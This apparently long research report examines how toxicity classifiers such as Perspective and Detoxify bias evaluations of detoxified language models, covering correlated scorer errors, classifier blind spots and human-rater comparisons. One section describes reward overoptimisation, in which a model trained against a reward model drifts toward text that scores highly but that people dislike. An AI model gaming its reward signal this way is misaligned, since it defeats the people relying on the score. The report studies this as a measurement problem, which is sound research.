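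The corrected figure is still uncertain because researchers estimate the error rates from labelled examples. If they measured the 2 per cent false-alarm rate on 500 harmless texts, sampling error in that measurement alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, nearly half the corrected rate. The HIV estimate of 2.4 per cent from Edwards and colleagues had a standard error of 3.7 points, partly because the study that supplied the error rates included only 32 people without HIV.

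### When the second classifier shares some of the errors

Few pairs of toxicity classifiers are likely to make fully independent errors. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect of such overlap in medicine. If two tests agree more often than the patients' true condition explains, the second test is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first. Similarly, a tagged model's outputs consist almost entirely of text that the first classifier would pass.

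Let r be the correlation between the two classifiers' decisions among toxic passages, and assume the same correlation among harmless ones. The errors are independent at r = 0 and identical at r = 1. Classifier B's chance of catching a toxic passage that classifier A missed is 0.7 × (1 − r), and its chance of wrongly flagging a harmless passage that classifier A passed is 0.02 × (1 − r). The true rate is 1.93 per cent in every row of this table.

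| r | Outputs flagged by B | Corrected rate | Drop implied by the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.31% | 1.93% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.1 | 3.03% | 1.52% | 3.3-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.76% | 1.11% | 4.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.48% | 0.70% | 7-fold |
| 0.4 | 2.20% | 0.30% | 17-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.93% | −0.11% | Impossible |
| 1 | 0.54% | −2.15% | Impossible |

At a correlation of 0.4, the corrected score from a separate classifier exaggerates the improvement more than the circular score does. The uncorrected score holds up better. The drop in classifier B's flagged rate stays smaller than the true drop until the correlation reaches about 0.44. (At 0.5 the flagged rate happens to equal the true rate, but only because misses and false alarms cancel out.)

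Shared false alarms distort the result more here than shared misses. With a correlation of 0.4, the corrected rate would be 1.34 per cent if only the misses overlapped and 0.89 per cent if only the false alarms did. So a scorer that catches the toxic text classifier A misses can still give misleading results if both wrongly flag the same harmless sentences, such as ones about gay people.

Published comparisons of toxicity classifiers don't settle how large the overlap is in practice, because two good classifiers agree mostly because both are right. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that, on a collection of tweets, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's Moderation API. In *Why So Toxic?*, Perspective and ToxicBert agreed on 96 per cent of their decisions. In the worked example, the two classifiers agree on 94 per cent of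 ordinary passages even when their errors are independent, and their decisions have a correlation of 0.43.

There are direct measurements of shared errors for language models used as judges, though on tasks other than toxicity.

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
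- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. Among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, it was 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. Between frontier models and small open ones it was only 0.07.

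These figures are only a rough guide, because they cover all items together, while the table above separates toxic from harmless text. If they applied to each group separately, a pair at 0.07 would give a corrected rate of about 1.64 per cent, fairly close to the truth, and a pair at 0.56 would give an impossible rate. Judges from different developers could still make the same errors, and the errors of the most accurate judges overlapped the most.

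Adding more scorers helps less when their errors are correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)r] independent votes. By this formula, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6.

Researchers also can't safely skip the human labels when they measure a second classifier's error rates. If they use classifier A's decisions as the answer key instead, the second classifier can look more accurate than it is, because the two may make the same mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical medical example, in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent appears to have a sensitivity of 96 per cent when its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test.

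Statistical models can also estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several tests, usually by assuming that the tests' errors are independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* reports simulations in which the bias from wrongly assuming independence grew with the correlation between errors and could spread to the estimates for tests that shared no errors with the others. The usual checks were worst at detecting correlated errors when the condition being tested for was rare, as toxic text should be in the output of a model trained on tagged text.

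### Which assumptions matter

The 1.93 per cent rests on several assumptions, some of which matter much more than others.

**The missed toxic text stays as common as it was in the "good" training text.** This assumption matters most. A model might learn from the tags to avoid more kinds of toxicity than classifier A detects, and write fewer sneers as well as fewer insults. If it wrote half as many of the toxic passages that classifier A misses, the true rate would be 1.14 per cent, a 4.4-fold drop. Or it might replace open insults with veiled ones. If it wrote twice as many of the missed passages, the true rate would be 3.50 per cent, only a 1.4-fold drop. Classifier A would flag 0.54 per cent of the outputs in both cases.

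Assuming that the remaining 540 flagged outputs are toxic at the same rate as the flagged training text makes little difference. The true toxicity rate would be 1.58 per cent if all 540 were false alarms and 2.12 per cent if all were toxic.

**The same threshold applies to tagging and scoring.** A stricter cut-off for the tags, like the one Korbak and colleagues used, should reduce the distortion. If it raised the tagging sensitivity to 90 per cent but also put 30 per cent of harmless text in the "bad" group, the "good" text would be only 0.75 per cent toxic. A model that learned the tags perfectly would therefore achieve a real drop of 6.7-fold.

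The example assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on training passages and on outputs. This assumption fails if the classifier scores single sentences in training but whole outputs in evaluation. Korbak and colleagues used it this way, so their result may be less circular than the example.

The calculation assumes that every text is either toxic or not. People disagree about which texts are toxic, so p, s and f depend on whose judgement counts as the truth. A classifier could have a sensitivity of 80 per cent by one group's standards and 50 per cent by another's, and the same tenfold measured drop would then be a much larger improvement by the first group's standards.

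The example also counts flags, whereas Korbak and colleagues reported an average score. Putting their drop straight into the formula therefore wouldn't give a true rate, and the 2.6-fold figure is not an estimate of what their model achieved.

### Choosing settings by the same score

Developers add a further bias if they use the same toxicity score to choose settings, as Korbak and colleagues did with their cut-off. The size of this bias depends on how much of the difference in scores between settings comes from the classifier's errors rather than from real differences in toxicity.

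Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If the measured value is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise).

Suppose ten cut-offs lead to true toxicity rates with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the classifier's quirks add noise of the same size. The lowest of the ten measured rates will on average be about 0.44 points lower than the typical one. According to the formula, half of that difference, about 0.22 points, is a real gain.

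Some of this noise comes from chance in which texts the model generated. Researchers can remove that part by generating a fresh batch, but the classifier's own errors will still favour the same setting. A second classifier with different errors would remove most of that advantage.

This bias affects some of Korbak and colleagues' comparisons more than others. For the other methods that used Detoxify's scores, they chose the method-specific settings in the same way as they chose the cut-off for the tags. The ordinary model had no such settings, and they tuned its learning rate and batch size by how well it predicted the training text. The comparison with the ordinary model therefore slightly favours tagging, while the comparison between tagging and filtering is fairer. Choosing among a few cut-offs is unlikely to explain much of a tenfold drop, but it could easily decide which of two similar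 methods scores better.

### Why reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a classifier

Reinforcement learning scores the text a model writes and updates the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model can start producing strange text that scores highly but that people dislike, even if such text almost never occurs in ordinary writing.

Gao and colleagues measured this with models from the GPT-3 family. They used a large reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the scores from both reward models rose at first. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's fell.

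The same pattern appeared with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The true gain was close to d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the small reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected text has moved from what the model would normally write. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the output is worse than it would be without optimisation.

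Conditional training doesn't involve this search. The model imitates text that already existed when the classifier scored it, and people wrote nearly all of that text for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In the worked example, a model that learns the tags perfectly writes toxic text that classifier A misses in 1.59 per cent of its outputs, up from 1.5 per cent, and training doesn't push that rate any higher. The true toxicity rate also can't rise above its original 5 per cent as long as the classifier flags toxic text more often than harmless text, whereas reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this.

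The divergence is also small. If a model reproduces only the "good" text, its KL divergence from the original text is −ln(0.946), or about 0.06 per passage. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9, and Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, which gives about 10. They warn that equal divergences can mean different things for different methods, so this comparison is loose, but best-of-n closely resembles tagging because both select from text produced without the scorer.

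A newer result ties the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the true gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. They confirmed the pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no real improvement and may do harm. More feedback raises this limit very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

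A single round of tagging is probably far below that limit, since the natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6 and the divergence in the example is 0.06 per passage. But the theory of Aouad and colleagues covers errors from having too few comparisons, and more labels from the same people wouldn't correct a blind spot that the classifier learned from them.

Developers can reintroduce the pressure by having the tagged model write new text, tagging that text with the same classifier, training on it and repeating the process. Toxic text that the classifier misses can then become more common with each round. The two reinforcement-learning methods that Korbak and colleagues tested only reweighted existing training text, so in this respect they are closer to tagging than to the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

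## What do the common toxicity classifiers miss or wrongly flag?

Detoxify and Perspective, the usual candidates for a second scorer, were both trained on labels from people who followed Jigsaw's instructions. If a team tags text with one and checks the results with the other, the check is therefore less independent than it may seem.

### How closely Detoxify and Perspective are related

Detoxify is a set of three models, one for each of Jigsaw's public competitions. Unitary's model card lists where the training comments came from.

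| Detoxify model | Competition | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2018, on detecting types of toxicity such as threats and insults | Wikipedia |
| unbiased | 2019, on reducing bias against comments that mention identities | Civil Comments |
| multilingual | 2020, on several languages | Both |

Unitary's team explained in Scientific American that the second and third competitions addressed specific limitations of Jigsaw's Perspective API. The "unbiased" model is therefore partly an attempt to fix one of those limitations.

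Up to ten annotators rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The description of "toxic" added a few words to Perspective's public definition to include comments that might make the reader give up on sharing a view. Welbl and colleagues adapted Perspective's instructions for their own raters and describe nearly the same four options.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They also describe a mismatch in Perspective's labels. The public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but annotators could apply the label if either condition held. Swearing that would drive nobody away could then count as toxic. The definition on Unitary's card also requires both conditions, so the two sets of labels may not match exactly.

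The training data for Perspective and Detoxify also differ. Perspective was trained on 38 million records and covers 18 languages, while Detoxify covers seven. Outsiders can't work out how many comments the two training sets share, because Jigsaw didn't fully document its sources or who its annotators were.

*Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two tools' general toxicity scores, almost the same as the 0.85 that *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* found on tweets. The correlation was only 0.56 for identity attacks, 0.51 for threats and 0.42 for severe toxicity. So the tools differ, but they agree most on the general score, which is the one that tagging studies usually report.

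If a team tags with Detoxify and the outputs also score low on Perspective, the two tools may both be missing the same kinds of toxic text, and the correlations above don't show how often this happens. A high score from Perspective would be more useful, since it would reveal something Detoxify had missed.

### Abuse that gets a low score

Most of the evidence on specific errors concerns Perspective, but that doesn't mean Perspective is worse than other classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published its own bias tests and much of its documentation, so outsiders know more about Perspective's failures than about those of its closed competitors.

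Toxicity classifiers often miss hostility that contains no crude words. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) compares Perspective's scores with researchers' hand coding of tweets. Tweets with explicit misogyny averaged 0.572, and those with implicit misogyny averaged 0.493. Both averages are below 0.7, which the study gives as Google's recommended threshold. Only the explicit average exceeds 0.5, the usual threshold for counting text as toxic in tests of language models.

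These are averages, so they don't show what share of tweets Perspective missed, but they suggest that a strict cut-off would help with tagging. The NVIDIA team gave its non-toxic tag only to passages that scored below 0.1, so a tweet with the average score for either kind would not get that tag.

Hartmann and colleagues cite *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit with the same first author, as evidence that Perspective misses implicit hate. They also cite Mihaljević and Steffen (2022), who found that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level.

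The 2023 misogyny study is closer to this report's problem because it used Detoxify to score text written by language models. The researchers built two sets of training text from Reddit communities of "incels" ("involuntary celibates"), men who define themselves by their lack of a sexual partner and whose forums are often hostile to women. The two communities differed mainly in how misogynistic they were, so the models trained on their text should have differed in the same way.

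Counting words from a list of misogynistic terms distinguished the two models, but Detoxify's scores did not, because two ways of summarising them ranked the models in opposite order. Detoxify may still have flagged plenty of text from both models, so this isn't strictly a blind spot. But anyone using its scores to check whether a change in training had reduced misogyny would have got an answer that depended on the choice of summary. A word list is also a crude measure, though here it agreed with what researchers already knew about the communities.

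Classifiers can also miss abuse that comes from a place or language that the training comments hardly cover. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) shows this with pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or phrase.

| First version | Perspective score | Second version | Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi swear word | 0.10 | English equivalent | 0.97 |
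| "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists | 0.18 | "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| "Tamilian", a person from Tamil Nadu | 0.74 | "Californian" | 0.17 |
| "muslims", in a prayer for those who suffer | 0.67 | "people" | 0.36 |

The first two rows are misses and the other two are false alarms. Four pairs are too few to show how common such errors are, so Ghosh and colleagues also ran a systematic search. They collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines and, for each country, looked for words unusually common in the tweets that Perspective rated toxic. They substituted each noun for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I really dislike *person*". Then they grouped the words by how much they changed the score, and recruited 25 people in each country to judge how offensive the words were.

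Some local slurs raised Perspective's toxicity score only weakly or not at all. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" did raise the score, but raters found them no more offensive than words that barely changed it. The pattern was less clear in Nigeria, where raters found the corresponding group of words more offensive than the researchers had expected. The search for slurs probably missed some. It started from tweets that Perspective had rated toxic, so it could find an unfamiliar slur only if that slur tended to appear near words Perspective recognises.

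Politics supplies the lowest accuracy figure. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), whom Hartmann and colleagues cite, compared Perspective's scores with human coding of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

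An F1 score of 0.33 could mean that a classifier caught every uncivil tweet but only one in five of its flags was right, or that it missed two-thirds of the uncivil tweets and two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Political incivility isn't the same as toxicity, though, since a politician can be uncivil without being likely to drive anyone out of a discussion. The score is therefore more useful as evidence of the risk in using Perspective to detect a related concept than as a measure of how accurately it detects toxicity.

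In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), people rated the civility of a month of three American television news programmes and saw significant differences between them. Perspective couldn't reliably tell the programmes apart. Its scores were noisy for passages that people rated between civil and borderline civil, and most of what a tagged model writes under the "good" tag should fall in that range. A small difference between two low scores may therefore mean very little.

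Perspective ignores abuse that comes late in a long text, whatever its wording, because of a 501-character limit (Talas and Hutchings, 2023).

Retraining hasn't removed all the misses. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins tested Perspective, after its major 2022 update, on a new collection of difficult examples and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. They chose hard examples, so the test shows that the weaknesses exist but doesn't measure how often they matter in ordinary text.

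There is no obviously better tool to replace Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tonneau and colleagues in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in real-world settings but still did better than the classifiers built by academics.

### Harmless text that gets a high score

The best-known false alarms involve words for groups of people. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 Perspective rated "I am a woman" twice as toxic as "I am a man", but that it had improved greatly three years later. Jigsaw's 2019 competition scored entrants partly on this kind of bias, and Detoxify's "unbiased" model came out of that competition.

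The problem persisted in 2021, when Welbl and colleagues examined text generated by their most strictly filtered model. Of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Some of those may well have been toxic, but the team inspected outputs by hand and found that identity mentions were disproportionately common among the false alarms.

Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that classifiers are more likely to flag tweets in African-American English than tweets in "White-aligned English" (usage more typical of white Americans). They then used both kinds of tweets to prompt an ordinary model and the model trained on the most strictly filtered text.

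| Model | Measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | Average human toxicity rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Filtered | Average human toxicity rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

By Perspective's scores, both models produced more toxicity when prompted in African-American English, and the relative gap was larger after filtering. Human raters saw little difference, but the two measures aren't directly comparable because toxicity probability is calculated over prompts rather than single continuations. The human averages also come from only 100 outputs per setting, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a modest real gap.

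Perspective also raises two kinds of false alarm because it scores a text without information about who wrote it or why. Some groups use slurs about themselves in a friendly or defiant way. Hartmann and colleagues cite 2021 studies by Dias Oliva and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues, which found that Perspective flags these reclaimed slurs too often. They also cite Gligorić and colleagues (2024) on counterspeech, which often quotes hateful language to answer it, and classifiers mislabel the quotation as an attack.

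A classifier that flags a reclaimed slur could be wrong when tagging training text but right when scoring a model's output. The flag is a mistake if a member of the group wrote the training text. It may be justified in a model's output, since Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so can't safely reclaim a slur, though they accept that some applications are exceptions.

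According to Unitary's model card, Detoxify is likely to label a comment toxic if it contains words associated with profanity or insults, whatever the tone or intent, even when the writer is joking or being self-deprecating. For example, a classifier that relies on individual words may flag "That was a bloody good film", though the sentence isn't hostile. The card adds that this tendency could produce bias against groups that are already vulnerable.

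*Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A team that used Perspective with a single cut-off to tag a multilingual collection would tag too much harmless German text as "bad".

Whether these count as errors depends on whose standard is used, and people's standards differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50 per cent of participants agreed with Perspective when it rated content 90 per cent likely to be toxic. With other factors held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+ as for those who did not.

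### What a model learns from wrong tags

When a classifier misses abuse, the abuse ends up among the "good" text, as with the invented sneer about the valley people. The sentences that Ghosh and colleagues tested are real examples that could be mislabelled in the same way. At a cut-off of 0.5, the sentence with the Hindi swear word and the one about "presstitutes" would both be tagged non-toxic. Under the NVIDIA team's rule, the "presstitutes" sentence would get no tag, and the one with the swear word would be on the borderline.

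False alarms do a different kind of damage. In the previous section's worked example, suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 training passages are harmless ones that mention gay people, and the classifier wrongly flags 300 of them. Those 300 make up 5.6 per cent of the 5,400 "bad" passages, while the remaining 700 make up 0.74 per cent of the 94,600 "good" passages.

If the model learns the tags perfectly, harmless mentions of gay people fall by about a quarter under the "good" tag, from 1 per cent of passages to 0.74 per cent. Such passages are seven and a half times as common after the "bad" tag as after the "good" tag, so the model learns a much stronger association between these mentions and the "bad" tag than that drop suggests.

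The closest experimental evidence comes from other ways of making a model less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2. One trained it further on non-toxic comments, two steered its choice of words, and one generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic. All four relied on Civil Comments, the dataset used to train Detoxify's "unbiased" model.

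Xu and colleagues measured the damage mainly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The steering method PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened such gaps. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and with the other steering method, GeDi, the ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest settings tested.

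These figures may understate the harm, because Xu and colleagues used Perspective to select the harmless tweets. The test therefore excluded any harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged, which are the tweets a detoxified model would be most likely to handle badly.

The team also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. The raters found the detoxified text less toxic but lower in quality, and the quality fell further when the prompt was in African-American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject after such prompts. Further training on non-toxic comments, which resembles tagging more than the steering methods do, was the only method whose output raters didn't find less fluent than the original model's.

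Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the bias. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so words for those groups are common in the toxic examples. Xu and colleagues expected models trained with control tags to show similar biases but didn't test any.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering. They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token, on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds. The ordinary model had almost the same loss on sentences about women (3.414) and men (3.412), but after filtering, the loss rose more for women. It also rose more for sentences about marginalised ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The largest rise was for Hispanic Americans, although the ordinary model had its lowest loss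 on text about them.

Filtering also raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. The ordinary model already had trouble with African-American English, which made up only 0.07 per cent of its training documents.

Tagging might do less harm than filtering, because it keeps the flagged text. A tagged model still learns from dialect and from harmless passages about minorities, and it could draw on them when it reads a user's message. But the user asks it to write under the "good" tag, where such text is scarce. If someone writes to it in African-American English, the model must continue a kind of text it has mostly seen after the other tag. The size of the effect would depend on the false-alarm rate for each group, which a cut-off as strict as 0.00056 would raise.

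Average measures of ability might not reveal the problem. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's outputs accepts at least a share ε of texts, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts at least 1 text in 100, the limit is about 0.046, even if the classifier flags every mention of a female actor. The proof covers only filters on outputs, but Welbl and colleagues warn that filtering the training text raises similar concerns. Similarly, the small drop in GLUE scores that Korbak and colleagues reported for their tagged model shows little about which people and dialects disappeared from its writing.

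## What did human raters and separate classifiers find?

People who rated model outputs mostly agreed with the classifiers that detoxified models write less toxic text. But in the study that allows the closest comparison, raters typically saw about two-thirds of the improvement that Perspective measured. In another study, raters judged harmless many of the texts that Perspective still flagged. Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and comes from models long out of date, and very little of it concerns tags.

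### How well Perspective agreed with people at the start

Before relying on Perspective, Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgement. Three of them labelled 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 GPT-2 outputs, they agreed with it on 80 per cent, with a correlation of 0.65. With so few texts, chance could explain the lower agreement but probably not the lower correlation.

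One likely reason is that Perspective was trained on comments people wrote in discussions, which are a different kind of text from a model's output. The usual test also stops each continuation after 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues noticed that this can cut off a word such as "assistant" partway, leaving what looks like a swear word. They used longer texts that ended with a complete sentence, and found that Perspective's agreement with human raters tended to rise with length.

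People and Perspective disagreed on 20 per cent of the GPT-2 outputs, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether those were misses, false alarms or a mixture. The outputs also came from GPT-2 before anyone had used Perspective to change what it writes.

### High scores after strong filtering

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate outputs from an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters and from seven detoxified versions. They used three methods, separately and in combination:

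- They removed training documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.
- They screened the outputs with a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, which they had trained on Civil Comments. The software generated up to four continuations, stopped if one scored below 0.01, and otherwise returned the lowest-scoring of the four.
- They steered the model with PPLM as it wrote.

They selected 300 texts for each of the eight versions. A random sample would have contained hardly any high scores, so they chose 35 per cent from texts that Perspective scored below 0.25, 35 per cent from 0.25 to 0.5, and 15 per cent each from 0.5 to 0.75 and above 0.75. They then weighted the ratings to correct for this uneven sampling. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt.

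The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The instructions left several cases unclear, such as sarcasm, quoted abuse and rudeness towards Nazis.

Human raters found that the detoxification methods worked, and their average ratings mostly fell along with the average Perspective scores. But high scores became much less reliable. If Perspective's scores were true probabilities, people should have called at least three-quarters of the continuations scoring above 0.75 toxic. After the strongest interventions, most of these were false positives. For example, a description of a beer scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95.

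We would expect part of this from any imperfect classifier. When toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, even if the classifier is no worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering with the same classifier adds to the effect because it mainly removes the kinds of toxic text that the classifier would have flagged correctly.

The team also measured how well two classifiers' scores tracked the human ratings for each version.

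| Version | Correlation of BERT classifier with people | Correlation of Perspective with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Training text filtered at 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Training text filtered at 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Outputs screened with BERT | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Steered with PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Filtered at 0.05, outputs screened | 0.43 | 0.17 |
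| All three methods | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The first four rows are consistent with circular evaluation. Under the strictest filter, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30 for Perspective, which was used to filter the training text. It fell only from 0.59 to 0.54 for the BERT classifier, which was not used for filtering.

The fifth row is an exception. Screening outputs with BERT reduced Perspective's correlation with human ratings but left BERT's own slightly higher than before. This may be because the screening stopped after four attempts. When all four scored high, it kept the lowest-scoring one, so an output with a high BERT score probably was toxic. The last row deserves less weight than the others because only three texts from that version scored 0.75 or more.

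### False alarms and misses in the same model

Perspective can both exaggerate and overlook toxicity in a detoxified model's outputs, because it can flag many harmless texts while failing to flag many toxic ones.

In the worked example, classifier A flagged 540 of the tagged model's 100,000 outputs and missed about 1,577 toxic ones. If four in five of the flags were false alarms, only 108 of the flagged outputs would be toxic, but adding the misses would bring the total to about 1,685. The true rate would then be about 1.7 per cent, about three times the measured 0.54 per cent.

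A classifier that missed very few toxic outputs would overstate the toxicity rate instead. If it caught 99 per cent of them and still flagged 540 texts, with the same share of false alarms, only about 109 outputs would be toxic, and the measured rate would be about five times too high. So the finding that most high-scoring texts were harmless doesn't settle whether the measured rate is too high or too low. That also depends on how many low-scoring texts are toxic, and few studies ask anyone to read those.

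Welbl and colleagues had people rate texts that Perspective had scored low. About 105 of the 300 texts from each version came from the lowest quarter of the score range. They also told raters to count hostility without crude words, giving the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." The ratings could therefore have revealed toxic texts that Perspective had scored low, and they probably revealed a few. Within the lowest quarter, for the most strictly filtered model, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings after toxic prompts and 0.38 after non-toxic ones. If raters had called all of those texts harmless, their ratings would not have varied, and there could have been no correlation.

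The sample was too small to measure how often the classifier missed toxic text. If 1.59 per cent of low-scoring outputs were toxic, as in the worked example, 105 texts would contain fewer than two toxic ones on average, with about a 19 per cent chance of containing none. Each toxic text found would also raise the estimated toxicity rate by nearly one percentage point, because so few texts represent most of the model's output.

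Human checks are small partly because the work is unpleasant. To protect the raters, the team limited texts with scores above 0.5 to 30 per cent of the total. Even so, in a survey during the project, 62 per cent of raters reported at some point that the work harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

### Quark, which tags a model's own text

The human-rated method most like conditional training is Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied to the large version of GPT-2. It works in rounds:

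1. The model writes continuations of RealToxicityPrompts openings.
2. Perspective scores them, and the software sorts them into five equal groups, each with its own tag.
3. The model trains on all five groups with their tags. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original GPT-2.
4. The model writes new continuations under the tag for the least toxic group. These join the collection, and the process repeats.

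Perspective also scored the finished model, so the automatic evaluation is circular. Repeated rounds of tagging bring back the optimization pressure on the classifier that a single round largely avoids.

The toxicity probability measured by Perspective fell from 0.520 to 0.035, about 15-fold. Lu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on 100 prompts. Three raters saw pairs of continuations, one from Quark and one from another model, and chose the less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one, or neither.

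| Other model | Its toxicity probability (Quark: 0.035) | Quark less toxic | Other model less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 0.518 | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-2 trained further on the least toxic documents | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-2 with DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-2 with reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

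People saw no difference between Quark and ordinary GPT-2 in 72 per cent of ratings, but in the rest they preferred Quark by three to one, so the improvement was real. The paper reports that people rated Quark less toxic than every rival, but two of the comparisons in its table are ties. One of the tied rivals had ten times Quark's toxicity probability. On a second set of prompts, taken from creative writing, Quark beat all six rivals.

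The tie is weaker evidence against Quark than it seems, because toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, while raters saw single continuations. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that about 2.9 per cent of its continuations were toxic. The figure would be about 0.14 per cent for Quark, whose toxicity probability is 0.035, and about 1.8 per cent for the rival it tied with. Only about two in every hundred pairs would then include a continuation that Perspective counts as toxic, which is too few to show a difference reliably with 100 prompts.

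Raters found GPT-2 the ruder of the two in 21 per cent of cases, far more often than it crossed Perspective's threshold by this estimate, so most of the human verdicts must have been about milder differences. Welbl and colleagues similarly criticise paired comparisons because they can magnify small differences between two harmless texts. The result therefore supports the direction of Quark's improvement, but the three-to-one preference cannot be converted into a figure comparable with the 15-fold drop.

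### The same models scored by people and by Perspective

A fairer comparison needs both scores on the same scale. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to this. Each model, ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, generated texts, Perspective scored them, and the team trained the model further on the less toxic half. The training text had no tags, but Perspective both selected it and scored the trained models' outputs.

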